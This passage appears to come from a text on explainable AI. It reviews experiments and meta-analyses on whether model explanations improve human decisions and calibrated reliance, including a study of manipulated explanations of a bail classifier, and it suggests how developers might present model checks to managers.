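Earlier studies found that people make more accurate decisions when a model explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the models in those studies were usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified deceptive hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 87.0%. When the gap is that large, anything that persuades people to follow the model raises their accuracy, even if they follow it blindly.

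Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words from LIME.

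On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the model's confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that led to its answer. Explanations produced no significant gain on any task, even when a person had written them.

On the beer reviews and the admission test, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which can't be seen in the averages. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about five points when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see, so people learned to rely on it less.

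They also tried showing people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. A warning that the model is unsure can make people doubt its answer without helping them find the right one. This matters less for a deployment decision, because a manager with doubts can ask for another test.

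### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain such results differently in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it. If they are right, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

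They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of a maze's four exits was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. People could then check the suggestion by following the path and looking for a wall, which is much easier than solving a large maze.

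In the first study, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference on easy mazes, or on medium ones, where the researchers had expected an improvement. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when people earned more for a correct answer.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because the walls made the error in every wrong answer visible. If an attribution chart gives repayment status the highest score, however, readers can't tell from the chart whether the score is correct or whether the model should rely on that feature so heavily. The experiment therefore supports explanations that let people verify a claim, and many attribution charts don't let them do so.

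*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) supports the same idea outside mazes. It tested links from a chatbot's claims about data to the steps of the analysis behind them. People who had the links rated wrong claims as less accurate than people who saw program code or no explanation did. In a separate experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with the links than with no explanation. These results fit warranted trust, which requires people to trust correct claims more and wrong claims less, but the study measured ratings rather than decisions.

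### A decision about deployment

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied the decision whether to deploy a model. They built a classifier that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The law students in the study had unanimously said it should not use race or gender, but it used both. It also ignored prior jail terms and missed court dates, which the students wanted it to consider.

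The main experiment had 41 students, all with some knowledge of bail decisions. Each saw either the classifier itself or one of three explanations of it, and answered the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

| What students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the features they wanted | 10% |
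| Explanation with neither | 70% |
| Explanation with only the features they wanted | 88% |

All three explanations matched the classifier's predictions in at least 97% of cases, so that figure barely distinguishes them. The percentages for the students are rough because each group had only about ten people, but a 60-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

The study had no sound model, so it cannot show whether the explanations would have widened or narrowed the gap in trust between good and bad models. The students who saw the classifier itself are a useful substitute, because they show what informed people would decide. Manipulated explanations can win approval for a model that people would otherwise reject.

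Six more students could explore several explanations of the classifier interactively, and only one of them trusted it. This is encouraging, but six people are far too few to show that exploration protects stakeholders. The result for the classifier itself is a stronger reason to let stakeholders see a readable model directly, if there is one.

### Recent meta-analyses and experiments

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies that compared people who had a model's predictions and explanations with people who had only the predictions. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of about one point. Predictions and explanations together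 improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no help.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that did not describe how they assigned people to groups, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk. The gain from feature attributions was 0.11, about the same as for explanations in general. Haag measured accuracy, so these figures could include gains from people blindly following a good model.

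In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) looked for when explanations might help more. They re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people helped by a model usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Only 10 of the studies had conditions that showed participants the correct answer after each case.

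With explanations but no such feedback, people and model together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, though the interval from −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. The −0.31 is relative to the better of the two alone, not to the same people working with the model without explanations, so it doesn't mean that explanations made people less accurate.

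Feedback may help people learn when an explanation signals a mistake. But none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Bansal's participants received feedback after every answer, but explanations gave them no advantage over seeing the model's confidence.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that which kind of help works depends strongly on the task. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians made estimates alone, then with a model's predictions, then with explanations as well. The explanations did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their self-reported trust in it. Their confidence rose at each stage, perhaps only because they were repeating the task.

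Written reasons from a language model may make people too ready to reject what they are judging, as well as too ready to accept it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 other people screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw its reasons too. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which appears to cover the same study, reports that the reasons made people especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they failed more entries that an independent panel would have passed.

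### Presenting a check to stakeholders

These experiments suggest what a developer should show a manager or validator. For the scan classifier that relied on a hospital tag, the developer could present four items.

| Item | What the stakeholder sees | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | "The lesion should contribute most to the score" | Inferred |
| Failed checks | The tag contributed 0.55 and the lesion 0.25 | Inferred |
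| Intervention result | Without the tag, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and the cut-off is 0.5 | Inferred |
| Limits | The model misses disease in scans from hospitals that print no tags | Partly tested |

None of the experiments above showed stakeholders a developer's prior expectation. The closest evidence is that people who estimated apartment prices before seeing the readable model were no worse than others at correcting its mistakes, but that comparison is between separate experiments that also differed in other ways. Before showing stakeholders the chart, a presenter could ask them to write down which features the model should use and which it must not. In the bail study, the students' approval depended mainly on whether they saw race and gender, so she should report a test of each prohibited feature, even one that isn't on the chart.

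The main argument for showing failed checks is that people approved a bail model when its explanations left out the objectionable features, but almost nobody accepted it after seeing the full model. A complete record of checks also lets a validator see how many the developer ran before one came out well. Researchers still need to test whether reading about failures makes people better at judging models or just more reluctant to approve any of them.

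The intervention result is probably the most useful evidence for someone who can't read a Shapley chart. A manager can compare two scans and their scores, and can ask the developer to repeat the test on a scan she chooses. The maze experiments suggest that people rely on a model less blindly when checking is this easy, but the participants weren't deciding whether to approve a model. One striking pair of scans could mislead, so the developer should also report the result for a random sample.

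Warnings about limits have the best support, if they are specific. The message about the unusual apartment, shown beside the case it concerned, worked in a randomised experiment. General warnings look much weaker. Lakkaraju and Bastani told all their participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw the two reassuring explanations still chose to deploy the model. The general warning in the study by Adebayo and colleagues did not help SmoothGrad users either. A developer should therefore name the kind of scan on which the classifier fails and, if possible, have the software display the warning whenever such a scan appears.
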